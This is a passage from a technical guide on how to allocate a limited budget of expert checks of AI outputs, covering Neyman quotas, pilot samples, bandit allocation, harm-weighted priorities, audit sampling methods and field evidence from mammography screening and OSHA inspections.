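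In the paper's tests on survey, census and text data, the robust rule was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes better than both. The theoretical guarantee holds only for large samples, and a poor choice of the allowed error can still put the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. None of these tests compared the rule with score strata, which mostly beat it in the replays with question-answering systems.

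*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines LURE with prediction correction. The method subtracts a cheap model's prediction from each loss and adds back the average prediction over all outputs. It draws outputs in proportion to the expected size of the remainder, with a small uniform share mixed in. The weights multiply these remainders, which are usually smaller than the full losses, so a badly chosen probability does less harm to the estimate.

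The tests covered four tables of numerical data and two image collections, with up to 500 checks and 1,000 repetitions. The combined method nearly always had a lower median squared error than uniform sampling or plain LURE. On the image collections, plain LURE did worse than uniform sampling, probably because the model that predicted the losses was inaccurate. The combined method's confidence intervals needed no more checks than the alternatives to reach their nominal coverage. The tests didn't include language models or score strata, so the method hasn't been tested under the conditions in which other active methods struggled.

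### Keeping to the budget

Many active methods decide independently whether to check each output, so they meet the budget only on average. With the chances from the running example, the number of checks has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 14. Almost half of all draws would need more than 200 checks. In the replays by Liu and colleagues, the robust method went over its budget in about 48% of runs. The overruns didn't explain its results, since it still beat the strata for only four systems when the strata had the same number of checks.

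If 200 checks is a firm limit, the planner can use LURE, which draws a fixed number of outputs. Merad and colleagues' software instead shuffles the outputs, decides one at a time whether to check each, and stops when the budget runs out. Because the order is random, the outputs it has reached are roughly a random sample of the whole. The planner can also aim for fewer checks on average, such as 175. Then only about one draw in 40 needs more than 200, and the standard error rises by about 7%.

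## Learning the allocation while spending the budget

The Neyman rule requires the standard deviation of every stratum, which is unknown before the checks begin. A planner can estimate these from judge scores, which takes no expert time but fails where the judge is confidently wrong. Alternatively, the planner can run a pilot, using a first batch of expert checks to decide where the rest should go, or update the quotas after every batch until the budget runs out. Expert verdicts can reveal errors that the judge misses, but very few verdicts are available early in the process.

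### Why a small pilot misleads

Suppose the planner in the running example knows the standard deviations in B and C from earlier work and spends the first 40 of the 200 checks on A. At A's true error rate of 1%, the chance that the experts find no errors is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If they find none, A's estimated standard deviation is zero, and so is its Neyman quota. A planner who follows that quota spends the other 160 checks on B and C, and A gets no more checks even though it contains 80% of the outputs.

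This does little harm if A makes that few errors. But if 5% of its outputs were wrong, the pilot would still find no errors 13% of the time. The planner would then treat A's error rate as zero, and the estimate for the whole population would be about four percentage points too low.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group, where the Neyman rule assigns more people to the group with more variable outcomes. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, a Neyman split based on the pilot is less precise than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. For a strongly skewed distribution, the ranges widen to 0.49 to 2.22 with 20 people and 0.64 to 1.61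 with 50. In the ten completed economics experiments they examined, the two groups often had very similar standard deviations, so basing the split on a small pilot would probably have made those experiments less precise.

The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. A Neyman split can at best halve the variance of an equal split, while a split based on a misleading pilot can raise the variance without limit, because it may leave almost nobody in one group.

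A pilot is less reliable when kurtosis is high, meaning that more of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. For an outcome that is wrong with probability p, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. That gives 98 in A, 8 in B and 1.2 in C, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. So a pilot is least reliable in a stratum with very few errors, which in many AI systems is also the largest.

### Minimum counts, shrinkage and smoothing

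The planner can restrain the naive rule in several simple ways. A minimum count guarantees A at least half its proportional quota, which is 80 checks. Shrinkage averages the naive and proportional quotas. Smoothing adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct output to the pilot results, so zero errors in 40 checks becomes one in 42, or 2.4%.

The table shows what each does after a pilot that finds no errors in A. The last two columns give the typical error of the final estimate (the square root of its MSE) in percentage points, for two possible true error rates in A. The estimate uses all 200 checks, including those in the pilot.

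| After a clean pilot | Total checks in A/B/C | A is 1% wrong | A is 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Neyman | 40/104/56 | 0.97 | 4.04 |
| Minimum of 80 in A | 80/78/42 | 0.98 | 2.51 |
| Halfway to proportional | 100/67/33 | 0.98 | 2.21 |
| Smoothing | 127/47/26 | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Proportional | 160/30/10 | 1.27 | 1.92 |

The three remedies barely increase the typical error if A is as clean as it looks, and reduce it by 38% to 51% if it isn't. Smoothing does much better than proportional quotas in the first case and nearly as well in the second.

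Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, objects to fixed minimums because they take no account of how much the pilot has revealed. A high minimum holds the planner back even after a large pilot has settled the question, and a low one gives little protection after a small pilot. Yamin's own rule, also for experiments with two groups, calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints. For outcomes between 0 and 1, each limit lies this far from the pilot's estimate:

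√(2 ln(1/b) / (m − 1)),

where m is the number of pilot observations in the group and b is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 40 observations and b = 1.25%, the distance is 0.47. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome can't exceed 0.5 anyway, so such a pilot excludes very little and the split stays close to equal. As the pilot grows, the intervals shrink and the split moves towards the Neyman one. With several strata, a computer has to search for the quotas with the smallest worst-case loss, and an uninformative pilot leads back to proportional quotas.

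Yamin tested the rule in simulations based on four published field experiments. One experiment had four cells, for men and women with and without the treatment. Fixed proportional quotas gave a variance 5.6% above the ideal. Naive Neyman quotas were 72% above it with a pilot of 30 people, 26% with 100 and 9% with 250. They beat the fixed quotas only with 500, at 3.9%. Yamin's rule matched the fixed quotas up to 100 and reached 2.9% at 500. Some milder remedies that Cai and Rafi had proposed, such as first testing whether the standard deviations differ at all, still lost much precision with a pilot of 30.

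Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n, which comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case result. That is 100 out of 1,000 but only 34 out of 200. In the running example, 34 proportional checks would find one or two errors on average, too few to learn much about three strata. A budget of 200 is probably too small for a pilot whose only purpose is to set quotas, unless the planner combines the pilot with other information.

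### Updating after every check

A planner who continuously updates the allocation doesn't need to choose a pilot size. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) treats the allocation as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by choosing it. Researchers have applied the same idea to tax audits. In Ye, Lyu and Tao's version, the options are separate tasks, such as survey questions, and the planner wants to estimate an average for each from AI predictions and a limited number of human answers.

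If the planner knew everything in advance, the ideal number of human answers for task q would be proportional to

√(w_q A_q / c_q).

The weight w_q is the importance of the task, and c_q is the cost of one human answer. A_q measures how much human answers still vary after the planner subtracts the best multiple of the AI's prediction. It is small where the AI's predictions track human answers closely and large where they don't. When estimating one overall error rate from several strata, setting w_q to the square of each stratum's share of the outputs gives the Neyman formula with costs.

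As with Wright's method for whole-number quotas, a planner can reach this target by always making the most valuable next check. If task q has had n_q checks so far, another one lowers the weighted variance, per unit of cost, by about

w_q A_q / (c_q n_q²).

Suppose two equally important tasks have each had ten checks, and A is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The next check is worth 0.04 on the first task and 0.01 on the second, so it should go to the first.

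The planner doesn't know A_q, and using the current estimate in its place has the same problem as the naive pilot. A task that looks easy after a few lucky checks gets no more, so its estimate is never corrected. Ye and colleagues replace the estimate with an upper confidence bound, (√Â_q + ρ_q)², where Â_q is the estimate from the checks so far and ρ_q is a margin that shrinks as they accumulate. Each task starts with a few checks. The policy then uses these bounds to calculate the value of another check on every task, assigns the next check to the task with the highest value, updates that task's estimate and repeats. If experts work in daily or weekly batches, the planner can update between batches.

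In the running example, the margin would keep stratum A eligible for more checks. After 40 checks that found no errors, a 95% upper bound on A's error rate is 7.2%, so another check there still has some value. If the planner knows the standard deviations in B and C, A is next in line again once B has had nine checks and C has had five.

Ye and colleagues prove that the excess error over the ideal allocation shrinks in proportion to ln B/B², where B is the budget. They tested the policy on 68 multiple-choice questions from a survey, with 651 to 2,058 respondents per question. GPT-4o had also answered as a "digital twin" of each respondent, based on that person's profile. For 38% of the questions, its answers were no help in predicting the human ones. The table shows how far each method's error was above the ideal:

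| Human answers | Equal numbers | Pilot, then fixed quotas | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.8% | 21.1% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 10.0% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 10.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |

The pilot used 30% of the budget left after the starting checks and did worse than an equal split across questions at every budget except the largest. At 1,000 answers, it had covered only about six per question. Always following the current estimate, with no margin, did far worse than the pilot, at 127.6% above the ideal.

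The new policy cuts the excess from 10–12% to 2–6%, which saves about 6–8% of the human answers. This modest gain depends on how much the tasks differ. When the researchers rescaled the data so that all questions were equally hard, equal numbers were ideal and the policy lost 1.9%. When they exaggerated the differences, the excess was 40.3% for equal numbers and 11.7% for the policy. The figures measure only the quality of the allocation, using the true values of A_q, and leave out any extra error in the final estimates from using the same answers to learn the allocation and compute the estimates.

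Ye and colleagues advise using the policy only with at least about ten tasks and ten checks per task. A planner with three strata and 200 checks has too few tasks, but one who has to report a separate error rate for each of 15 kinds of output could use it.

### When judge scores beat a pilot

Liu and colleagues tested whether a pilot adds anything to judge scores that the planner already has, which the tests above did not measure. In their replays with 19 question-answering systems, they spent 50 of the 250 checks per system on a proportional pilot, about five in each of ten score strata, and then compared several ways to divide the other 200.

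The score-only rule set quotas from the judge's probabilities and ignored the pilot results. The learned rule set them from how much the judge's errors had varied in each stratum during the pilot. It had two safeguards. It took the square root of each standard deviation to reduce the differences between strata, and it returned to proportional quotas if any stratum showed no variation. On another dataset, which had 40 strata, the second safeguard applied in every replay with one of the two judges, so the pilot results never changed those quotas.

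When each stratum's estimate was the plain average of all its checks, learned quotas had a higher MSE than score-only quotas for all 19 systems. The median increase was 9.6%, and the largest was 71.6%. Five verdicts per stratum were apparently less informative for planning than the judge's own probabilities.

The pilot still helped, though not as planned, by guaranteeing each stratum a minimum number of checks. Score-only quotas beat proportional ones for 13 systems when they were used for the whole budget, and for 17 when the first fifth of the checks was allocated proportionally. For the system with the overconfident judge, the increase in MSE fell from 71.7% to about 25%. The score-only rule did not use the pilot's verdicts, so the whole improvement came from the total number of checks in each stratum.

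The researchers then averaged the learned quotas with fixed ones:

| Rule for the last 200 checks | Systems with lower MSE than score-only | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | – | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned, half score-only | 17 of 19 | 88.09–93.54% |

The mixture of learned and score-only quotas had the lowest MSE for most systems, with a median reduction of 7.4% compared with score-only quotas. Pilot verdicts seem to contain information that the scores lack, but five per stratum are too few to set the quotas on their own. The result didn't carry over well to three datasets of paired model answers, where the same mixture beat score-only quotas in only one of eight comparisons.

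The last column shows that, for every system, the most accurate mixture gave 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time, which matters to anyone who reports an interval.

### How reused pilot results distort the estimate

In the running example, the naive planner's estimate is biased even though every item checked is chosen at random. If the pilot finds no errors in A, that stratum gets no more checks and its estimate stays at 0%. If the pilot finds one error, the estimate is 2.5% and the Neyman rule raises A's total to about 128 checks. The 88 extra checks lower the estimate to about 1.5% on average. Later checks therefore correct a pilot estimate that is too high, but not one that is too low. Averaged over all possible pilots, the estimate for A is about 0.5% instead of 1%, and the overall estimate is 3.9% instead of 4.3%.

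The typical error is still only 1.04 points, about the same as with ideal Neyman quotas, because estimating 0% for a stratum whose true rate is 1% isn't far off. But when the pilot finds no errors in A, A contributes nothing to the estimated variance, so the standard error looks like 0.55 points, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true 4.3% only about 70% of the time. If A's true rate were 5%, the typical error would be 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 under proportional quotas.

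Liu and colleagues found the same distortion in real judgements, with learned quotas producing a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. The first of two fixes they tried counts each pilot verdict only for the output it concerns and estimates the rest of the stratum from the second batch alone. This is unbiased because, after the pilot, the second batch is an ordinary random sample. But it uses most of the pilot's information only to set quotas. Even with proportional quotas, it raised the MSE by about 19%. With 40 pilot checks out of 200 and a population of 10,000, the increase would be about 25%.

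The other method combines the pilot average with that estimate, using weights the planner fixes before seeing any results. It is also unbiased, because the pilot results can't change their own weight. With learned quotas, it beat an ordinary proportional sample without a pilot for only one of the 19 systems. The first method beat the proportional sample for none, and the biased plain average beat it for 14.

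Removing the bias didn't fix the intervals either. With fixed weights and learned quotas, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 84.97–92.99% of replays, depending on the system. The estimated variance was correct on average, but its median was only 55–75% of the true value. A few very large estimates offset many that were too small, and the small ones made their intervals too narrow. When the researchers substituted the true variance, which a real planner wouldn't know, coverage rose to 93.97–95.20%.

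The plain average was biased, and the estimate of its variance was inaccurate. Using the true variance raised the coverage of its confidence intervals from 75.24–91.22% to 86.76–95.06%, and subtracting the bias as well raised it to 94.74–95.24%.

A planner who only needs a good estimate can therefore accept some bias from a restrained pilot rule. A planner who must report an interval should either fix the quotas in advance or first test the whole procedure on past outputs that experts have checked in full.

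### Loosening oversight in stages

Sometimes the planner has to decide how much to check over time rather than where to check. Suppose a health service introduces an AI system that issues new prescriptions for a mild skin condition without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

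In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. If all 100 prescriptions are sound, an error rate above 3% is unlikely. This holds for later patients only if they resemble the first 100, who aren't a random sample of everyone who will use the service. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100.

The second stage measures errors but no longer prevents them, although a prompt review may limit the harm. If the physician reviews every decision and all 500 are sound, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not occurring in those 500 decisions.

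The weekly sample can show whether performance is changing, but slowly. Suppose the physician checks 20 random prescriptions a week. Finding no errors in one week rules out only error rates above 14%. Finding none for ten weeks rules out rates above 1.5%, provided that the rate stayed the same throughout. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one error in a week would rise from 18% to 64%, so the physician might need several weeks to distinguish the jump from bad luck. These figures hold only if the prescriptions are chosen at random rather than picked by the physician.

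The schedule tests safety only if someone decides beforehand how many errors will delay the next stage, because reaching a certain number of patients isn't evidence of safety in itself. Allowing no errors in the first 100 would hold back a system with a true error rate of 1% about 63% of the time. Allowing two would hold it back only 8% of the time, but two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as 6%. If the health service changes the model after the 500th patient, close checking should start again, because the earlier reviews were of the old version.

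## Weighting checks by what an error would cost

Most of the allocations so far treat all errors alike. In the running example, an error in A or B does ten times as much harm as one in C, and real outputs can differ far more. A planner can use harm to decide which errors to prevent, or can try to estimate the total harm they do. These goals are easy to confuse because both favour high-stakes outputs, but a planner would put 125 of the 200 checks in stratum A to estimate harm and none there to prevent it.

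### Preventing the most harm

A planner who wants experts to repair errors should pick the outputs where an hour of their time averts the most harm. For each output, let p be the chance that it is wrong, h the harm an error would do (including damage to any work that relies on the output), r the chance that a check leads to a successful repair, and t the time the check takes. Then

priority = p × h × r / t.

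Experts start with the highest priority and work down the list until their time runs out. This order prevents the most harm, or nearly the most, as long as no single check uses a large part of the budget.

If every repair succeeds and all checks take equally long, only p × h matters. This product is 0.1 units in A, 1.0 in B and 0.4 in C, so all 200 checks should go to B.

| Where the 200 checks go | Errors found | Harm averted |
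|---|---|---|
| All in B | 20 | 200 |
| Neyman quotas for the error rate (107/60/33) | 20 | 84 |
| All in C | 80 | 80 |
| Uniform sample | 9 | 50 |
| All in A | 2 | 20 |

B is the right target, although a team that measures its success by the number of errors it finds would choose C, which has the highest error rate. With a larger budget, the experts would finish all 1,500 outputs in B, then check C, then A.

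Differences in repair and in checking time can change the order. If the outputs in B go to customers at once, an expert may find most of the errors too late. With r at 30% in B, a check there averts only 0.3 units, less than in C. If r is unchanged but a check takes 15 minutes in B and five in C, an hour of checking averts 4.0 units in B and 4.8 in C.

Priorities also change as experts return verdicts, because errors cluster within sessions. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.2 in each stratum. Once an expert finds an error in a session from B, the next output in that session has a 28% chance of being wrong, and its priority rises from 1.0 to 2.8. An output in A from a session with a known error has a 21% chance of being wrong, so it moves ahead of any output in B from an unchecked session.

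### Estimating the total harm

Some planners want to know how much harm the errors would do if nobody caught them, for example to decide whether a system is worth running. Checks are then most useful in the strata where the total harm is most uncertain. The Neyman rule still applies, but each stratum's quota is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of harm per output. If a fraction p of the outputs in a stratum are wrong and each error does the same harm h, that standard deviation is h√(p(1 − p)).

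| Stratum | Outputs | Standard deviation of harm | Product | Quota to estimate harm | Quota to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.99 | 7,960 | 125 | 0 |
| B | 1,500 | 3.00 | 4,500 | 71 | 200 |
| C | 500 | 0.49 | 245 | 4 | 0 |

Checking an output in A prevents very little harm, but A is so large that a small mistake about its error rate would change the total a lot. Even a large mistake about C's error rate would hardly matter, because its 500 outputs could do at most 500 units of harm in total.

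With these quotas, the standard error of the estimated total is 898 units. It is 965 with the Neyman quotas for the error rate, 1,038 with proportional quotas and 1,062 with a uniform sample. Even the best quotas leave a 95% interval that extends about 1,760 units either way, compared with a true total of 2,500. Total harm is harder to estimate than the error rate because nearly all of it comes from the errors in A and B, and 200 checks find only about eight of those.

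The estimate gets much worse when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose four of the 80 errors in A do 200 units of harm each and the other 76 do none. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation in A rises from 1.0 to 4.5. The ideal quota for A becomes 177, and the standard error grows to about 2,900 units, which is more than the total being estimated. The sample includes none of the four harmful errors more than nine times in ten.

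Knowing which outputs could do this much harm solves the problem, which no allocation of 200 random checks can do. If only 40 outputs in A, such as payments above a certain size, could do 200 units of damage, experts can check all 40. That catches all four errors and averts 800 units of damage, or 20 per check.

### Large items and monetary unit sampling

Auditors handle large items in the same way. The PCAOB uses the term "tolerable misstatement" for the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. Auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one that could be misstated by that much on its own. They sample only from the rest.

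In an AICPA example, a company has added $2 million of fixed assets, made up of five items worth $1.6 million in total and 400 smaller ones worth $400,000. The auditor might examine all five large items. Even with 80% of the value covered, whether to sample the other 400 depends on the risk of a material misstatement in the remaining $400,000.

For the smaller items, auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. An item of $1,000 is then ten times as likely to enter the sample as an item of $100. AICPA illustrates the method with a balance of $500,000, a tolerable error of $15,000 and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the balance:

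1. The auditor divides the tolerable error by 3, the same factor as in the rule of three, to get an interval of $5,000. A balance of $500,000 contains 100 such intervals, so there will be 100 selections.
2. The auditor picks a random starting point between $1 and $5,000, say the 2,000th dollar.
3. Adding up the items in order, the auditor selects those that contain the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on.

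Any item of $5,000 or more is certain to be in the sample, so large items don't need a separate search. A $2,500 item has a 50% chance of being included, and a $50 item has a 1% chance.

If the auditor finds no errors, the balance is probably not overstated by more than $15,000. If the auditor does find errors, each one is assumed to affect its whole $5,000 interval at the same rate. A debt recorded at $100 but worth $30 is overstated by 70%, so it adds 70% of $5,000, or $3,500, to the estimated error. If the auditor finds two worthless debts recorded at $10 and $20, the estimated error is $10,000 and its upper limit is $31,500, more than twice the tolerable error. Those $30 of errors are enough to fail the balance because such small items were very unlikely to enter the sample, so finding two suggests that there are many more.

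Small errors in larger items are less alarming. In another of AICPA's examples, an auditor samples 281 loans from a bank's $5 million portfolio and finds a $9,000 loan overstated by $900 and a $500 loan overstated by $20. From these, the auditor estimates a total overstatement of about $2,400, with an upper limit of $43,735 at a 10% risk. That limit is below the tolerable error of $55,000, so the auditor accepts the balance.

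To use the method on AI outputs, the planner replaces dollars with potential harm, the harm an output would do if it were wrong. The outputs in the running example have a total potential harm of 95,500 units, so 200 selections give an interval of 477.5 units and expected quotas of 168, 31 and 1. These quotas differ from the ideal 125, 71 and 4 because the method ignores B's higher error rate. The method's estimate of total harm is about as precise as with proportional quotas, and the planner doesn't have to guess any error rates. A typical sample contains five errors, which give an estimated total harm of about 2,390 units and a 95% upper limit of about 5,020.

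The method's main weakness is that auditors designed it to find amounts that are too high. A debt recorded at $10 that should be $10,000 has almost no chance of being selected, and one recorded at zero has none. An AI output whose potential harm is underestimated is equally likely to be missed. The method also needs more checks when errors are common. If the auditor in the $500,000 example expects $3,000 of error, the sample grows from 100 items to 147.

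### Risk-limiting financial audits

Monetary unit sampling takes no account of which items look suspicious. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds an AI system's predictions while keeping the statistical guarantee. The goal is to estimate the misstated share of a company's money to a chosen precision with as few manual audits as possible. The auditor draws one transaction at a time, examines it, updates a confidence interval and stops when the interval is narrow enough. The term "risk-limiting" comes from election audits that test an announced result.

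The interval comes from a set of imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the misstated share, a computer opens an account with $1 and bets against that value on every draw. If W is the money in the account before a draw, the new amount is

W × [1 + λ(Z − μ)].

Z is the misstated money in the transaction, as a share of all the money, divided by the transaction's chance of selection on that draw. μ is the amount still to be found if m is correct, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is correct, Z equals μ on average, so the bets are fair and the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The 95% interval excludes every value of m whose account has reached $20.

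The bets stay fair whatever chances the auditor gives the remaining transactions, as long as he or she sets the chances and the bet before each draw. An AI system can therefore influence the choice of transactions without weakening the guarantee. Ideally, each chance would be proportional to the misstated money in the transaction, because Z would then be the same on every draw. Nobody knows these amounts in advance, so the auditor can instead use the recorded amount, as in monetary unit sampling, or multiply it by the misstated share that the AI system predicts.

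Multiplying by the prediction works only if the auditor knows how wrong the predictions can be. A badly misstated transaction with a tiny predicted share would produce a very large Z, and the bets must be small enough that no such draw can push an account below zero. Without a limit on the prediction errors, the bets become so small that the interval stays wide. For predictions of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues instead sample by recorded amount and use the predictions to adjust the results. The adjustment is zero on average, and they set its size from earlier draws, so it shrinks towards nothing if the predictions are useless.

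In simulations with 200 transactions, the researchers stopped auditing once the 95% interval was five percentage points wide. Some transactions were, on average, 10 to 1,000 times as large as the others. Sampling by amount needed fewer audits than uniform sampling in all four set-ups, and the difference was largest when only a few transactions were large. A simple version of uniform sampling had to examine all 200. Using predictions within 10% of the truth to guide the sampling reduced the number of audits further. The adjustment also reduced the number of audits when the predictions were a mixture of 90% truth and 10% noise, but the benefit shrank as the noise increased.

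A further test used house prices from King County as the recorded amounts. The researchers had to invent the misstatements, so they assigned arbitrary ones to a tenth of the sales and trained a model on these to generate the rest from features such as floor area. Other models then predicted the misstatements, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82. Sampling by amount again needed far fewer audits than uniform sampling, and the better predictions helped more. But because these misstatements were generated from the features, a second model can learn them fairly easily. Real mistakes and fraud may be much harder to predict, and the paper has no test on a real audit. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped to fund the paper.

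The method can also estimate the harm that remains after corrections. If the company corrects every misstatement the auditor finds, the auditor subtracts those amounts from both ends of the interval.

### A mammography trial with 106,000 women

The best field evidence for using AI scores to allocate experts' time comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, a model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

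Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, according to Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The rest were interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI cut the reading workload by 44.2%. If workload means the number of readings, that cut implies that only about 12% of examinations in the AI group had a second reader.

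Using fewer second readers for low-risk examinations explains the saved work but probably not the extra cancers found. Every examination in the standard group had two readers and none in the AI group had more than two, so the change in allocation could hardly have increased detection. The increase more likely came from showing radiologists in the AI group the risk scores and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. The trial didn't test the effect of this information separately from the allocation.

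The evidence on harm is also weaker than the evidence on detection. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of showing that the AI group did no more than 20% worse, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but the rate of interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Some of the extra cancers might safely have been left until the next screening round.

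The trial supports only part of the priority formula, because the scores estimated the chance of cancer but not how much harm a missed cancer would do.

### Targeted workplace inspections

A study of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) comes closer to the full formula, since it also predicts how much an inspection would help. Each year, OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme listed workplaces with high injury rates each year, using figures from two years earlier. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces from it at random, so researchers could compare similar workplaces that did and didn't get an inspection.

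Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. A direct comparison in their online appendix shows a smaller difference, with about 3.5% fewer serious injuries in the workplaces the software picked than in those it didn't (standard error 1.7 percentage points). The effect per inspection is larger because inspectors never visited some of the picked workplaces and later visited some of the others.

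The researchers then calculated how many injuries OSHA could have averted with different inspection lists. They trained one model to predict each workplace's injuries without an inspection and another to predict how many injuries an inspection would avert. To avoid overstating the results, they trained the models on a random half of the data and tested the lists on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted avertable injuries would have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's own lists did. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many.

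In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the same researchers estimate the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion over a decade. The dollar figure assumes that a serious injury costs society $53,529, a 2002 estimate they adjusted for inflation and rising medical costs. The 9% reduction comes from actual inspections, but the doubling comes from simulating lists that OSHA didn't use.

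Two tests support the simulation's results. Models trained only on data from 2001 to 2006 gave similar benefits for the lists of 2007 to 2010, so the gain doesn't depend on hindsight. The injury predictions were also about as accurate for workplaces outside the random sample (70% of the variance explained) as for those inside it (68%). The researchers couldn't test the predicted effects of inspections this way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. They also had to assume that workplaces wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the new lists, though they found no sign that workplaces had done so under the old ones.

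Some of the gain may come from counting injuries, whereas OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by injury rate. A large workplace with a moderate rate can have many more injuries than a small one with a high rate. Similarly, in the choice between B and C, the stratum with the highest error rate is the wrong target.

Predicted injuries worked nearly as well as predicted reductions, which suggests that a planner who can't estimate the chance of a successful repair may lose little by ranking AI outputs on p × h alone. However, this is one study of a very different kind of check, and the shortcut would fail if the most harmful errors were also the hardest to repair.

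### What a wrong guess about harm costs

OSHA could at least base its figures on medical bills and lost wages, but a planner comparing an insulting answer with a wrong invoice may have little more than a guess. Because the priority formula multiplies its factors, overestimating the harm threefold has the same effect as overestimating the chance of error threefold.

Whether a mistake changes the order of two strata depends on how far apart they are. B's priority is ten times A's, so B stays ahead even if the planner has overestimated the harm in B threefold and underestimated it in A threefold. But B's priority is only 2.5 times C's, so a single threefold mistake can reverse that order. The table shows how much harm 200 checks avert in four cases:

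| True harm per error | All in B | All in C | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the planner guessed | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| A third of the guess in B | 67 | 80 | 73 |
| Three times the guess in C | 200 | 240 | 220 |
| Both mistakes at once | 67 | 240 | 153 |

With one threefold mistake, B is no longer the best choice, but checking only B still averts 83% of the harm that the best choice would. With both mistakes, checking only B averts just 28%. Splitting the checks equally averts 64% with both mistakes, but only 70% if the guesses were right, when checking only B would be the best choice. The split is worth considering only if the planner thinks large mistakes in opposite directions are likely. Otherwise it's better to keep all the checks in B and spend a little time improving the harm figures for B and C, since no plausible correction to A's figure would change the plan.

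Wrong harm figures affect an estimate of total harm differently. If errors in B do a third of the harm that the planner assumed, the standard error is only about 8% higher with the 125/71/4 quotas than with the ideal ones. But the estimates centre on 2,500 units when the true total is 1,500. More checks can't correct this if experts judge outputs only as right or wrong. Experts should also record how much harm each error would have done, so that the planner can replace the assumed figures.

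### Scores that reflect only past failures

The Regulatory Review points out that a workplace with a poor safety record isn't necessarily the most dangerous one today. An automatic judge trained on past mistakes can be out of date in the same way. Suppose an update to the AI system introduces a new kind of error that the judge doesn't detect, and the error rate in A rises from 1% to 15%. A check in A now averts 1.5 units of harm, more than a check in B, and the errors in A would do 12,000 units of harm in total. A planner who checks only B sees nothing unusual. Retraining the judge on the new verdicts doesn't fix this, because they include more examples of errors in B but none of the new errors in A.

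The workplaces OSHA surveyed had to report their injuries whether or not an inspector had visited, so the researchers could test their predictions on workplaces without an inspection. But an error in an unchecked AI output may never be found, so the planner needs some random checks as well as targeted ones. Customer complaints, reversed payments and failed software tests can also reveal errors in unchecked outputs, but only the kinds that somebody notices.

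## Finding errors and measuring them with one budget

Spending all 200 checks on stratum B averts the most harm but gives no information about A and C, which contain 280 of the 430 errors. A uniform sample covers the whole population but averts only a quarter as much harm. Most organisations need to use the same experts both to catch errors now and to find out how many they are missing.

### The selective-labels problem

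Targeting also limits what a risk model can learn because it produces selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court may want to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime before trial, but the records show this outcome only for defendants whom judges released, since those in jail have little chance to commit one. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

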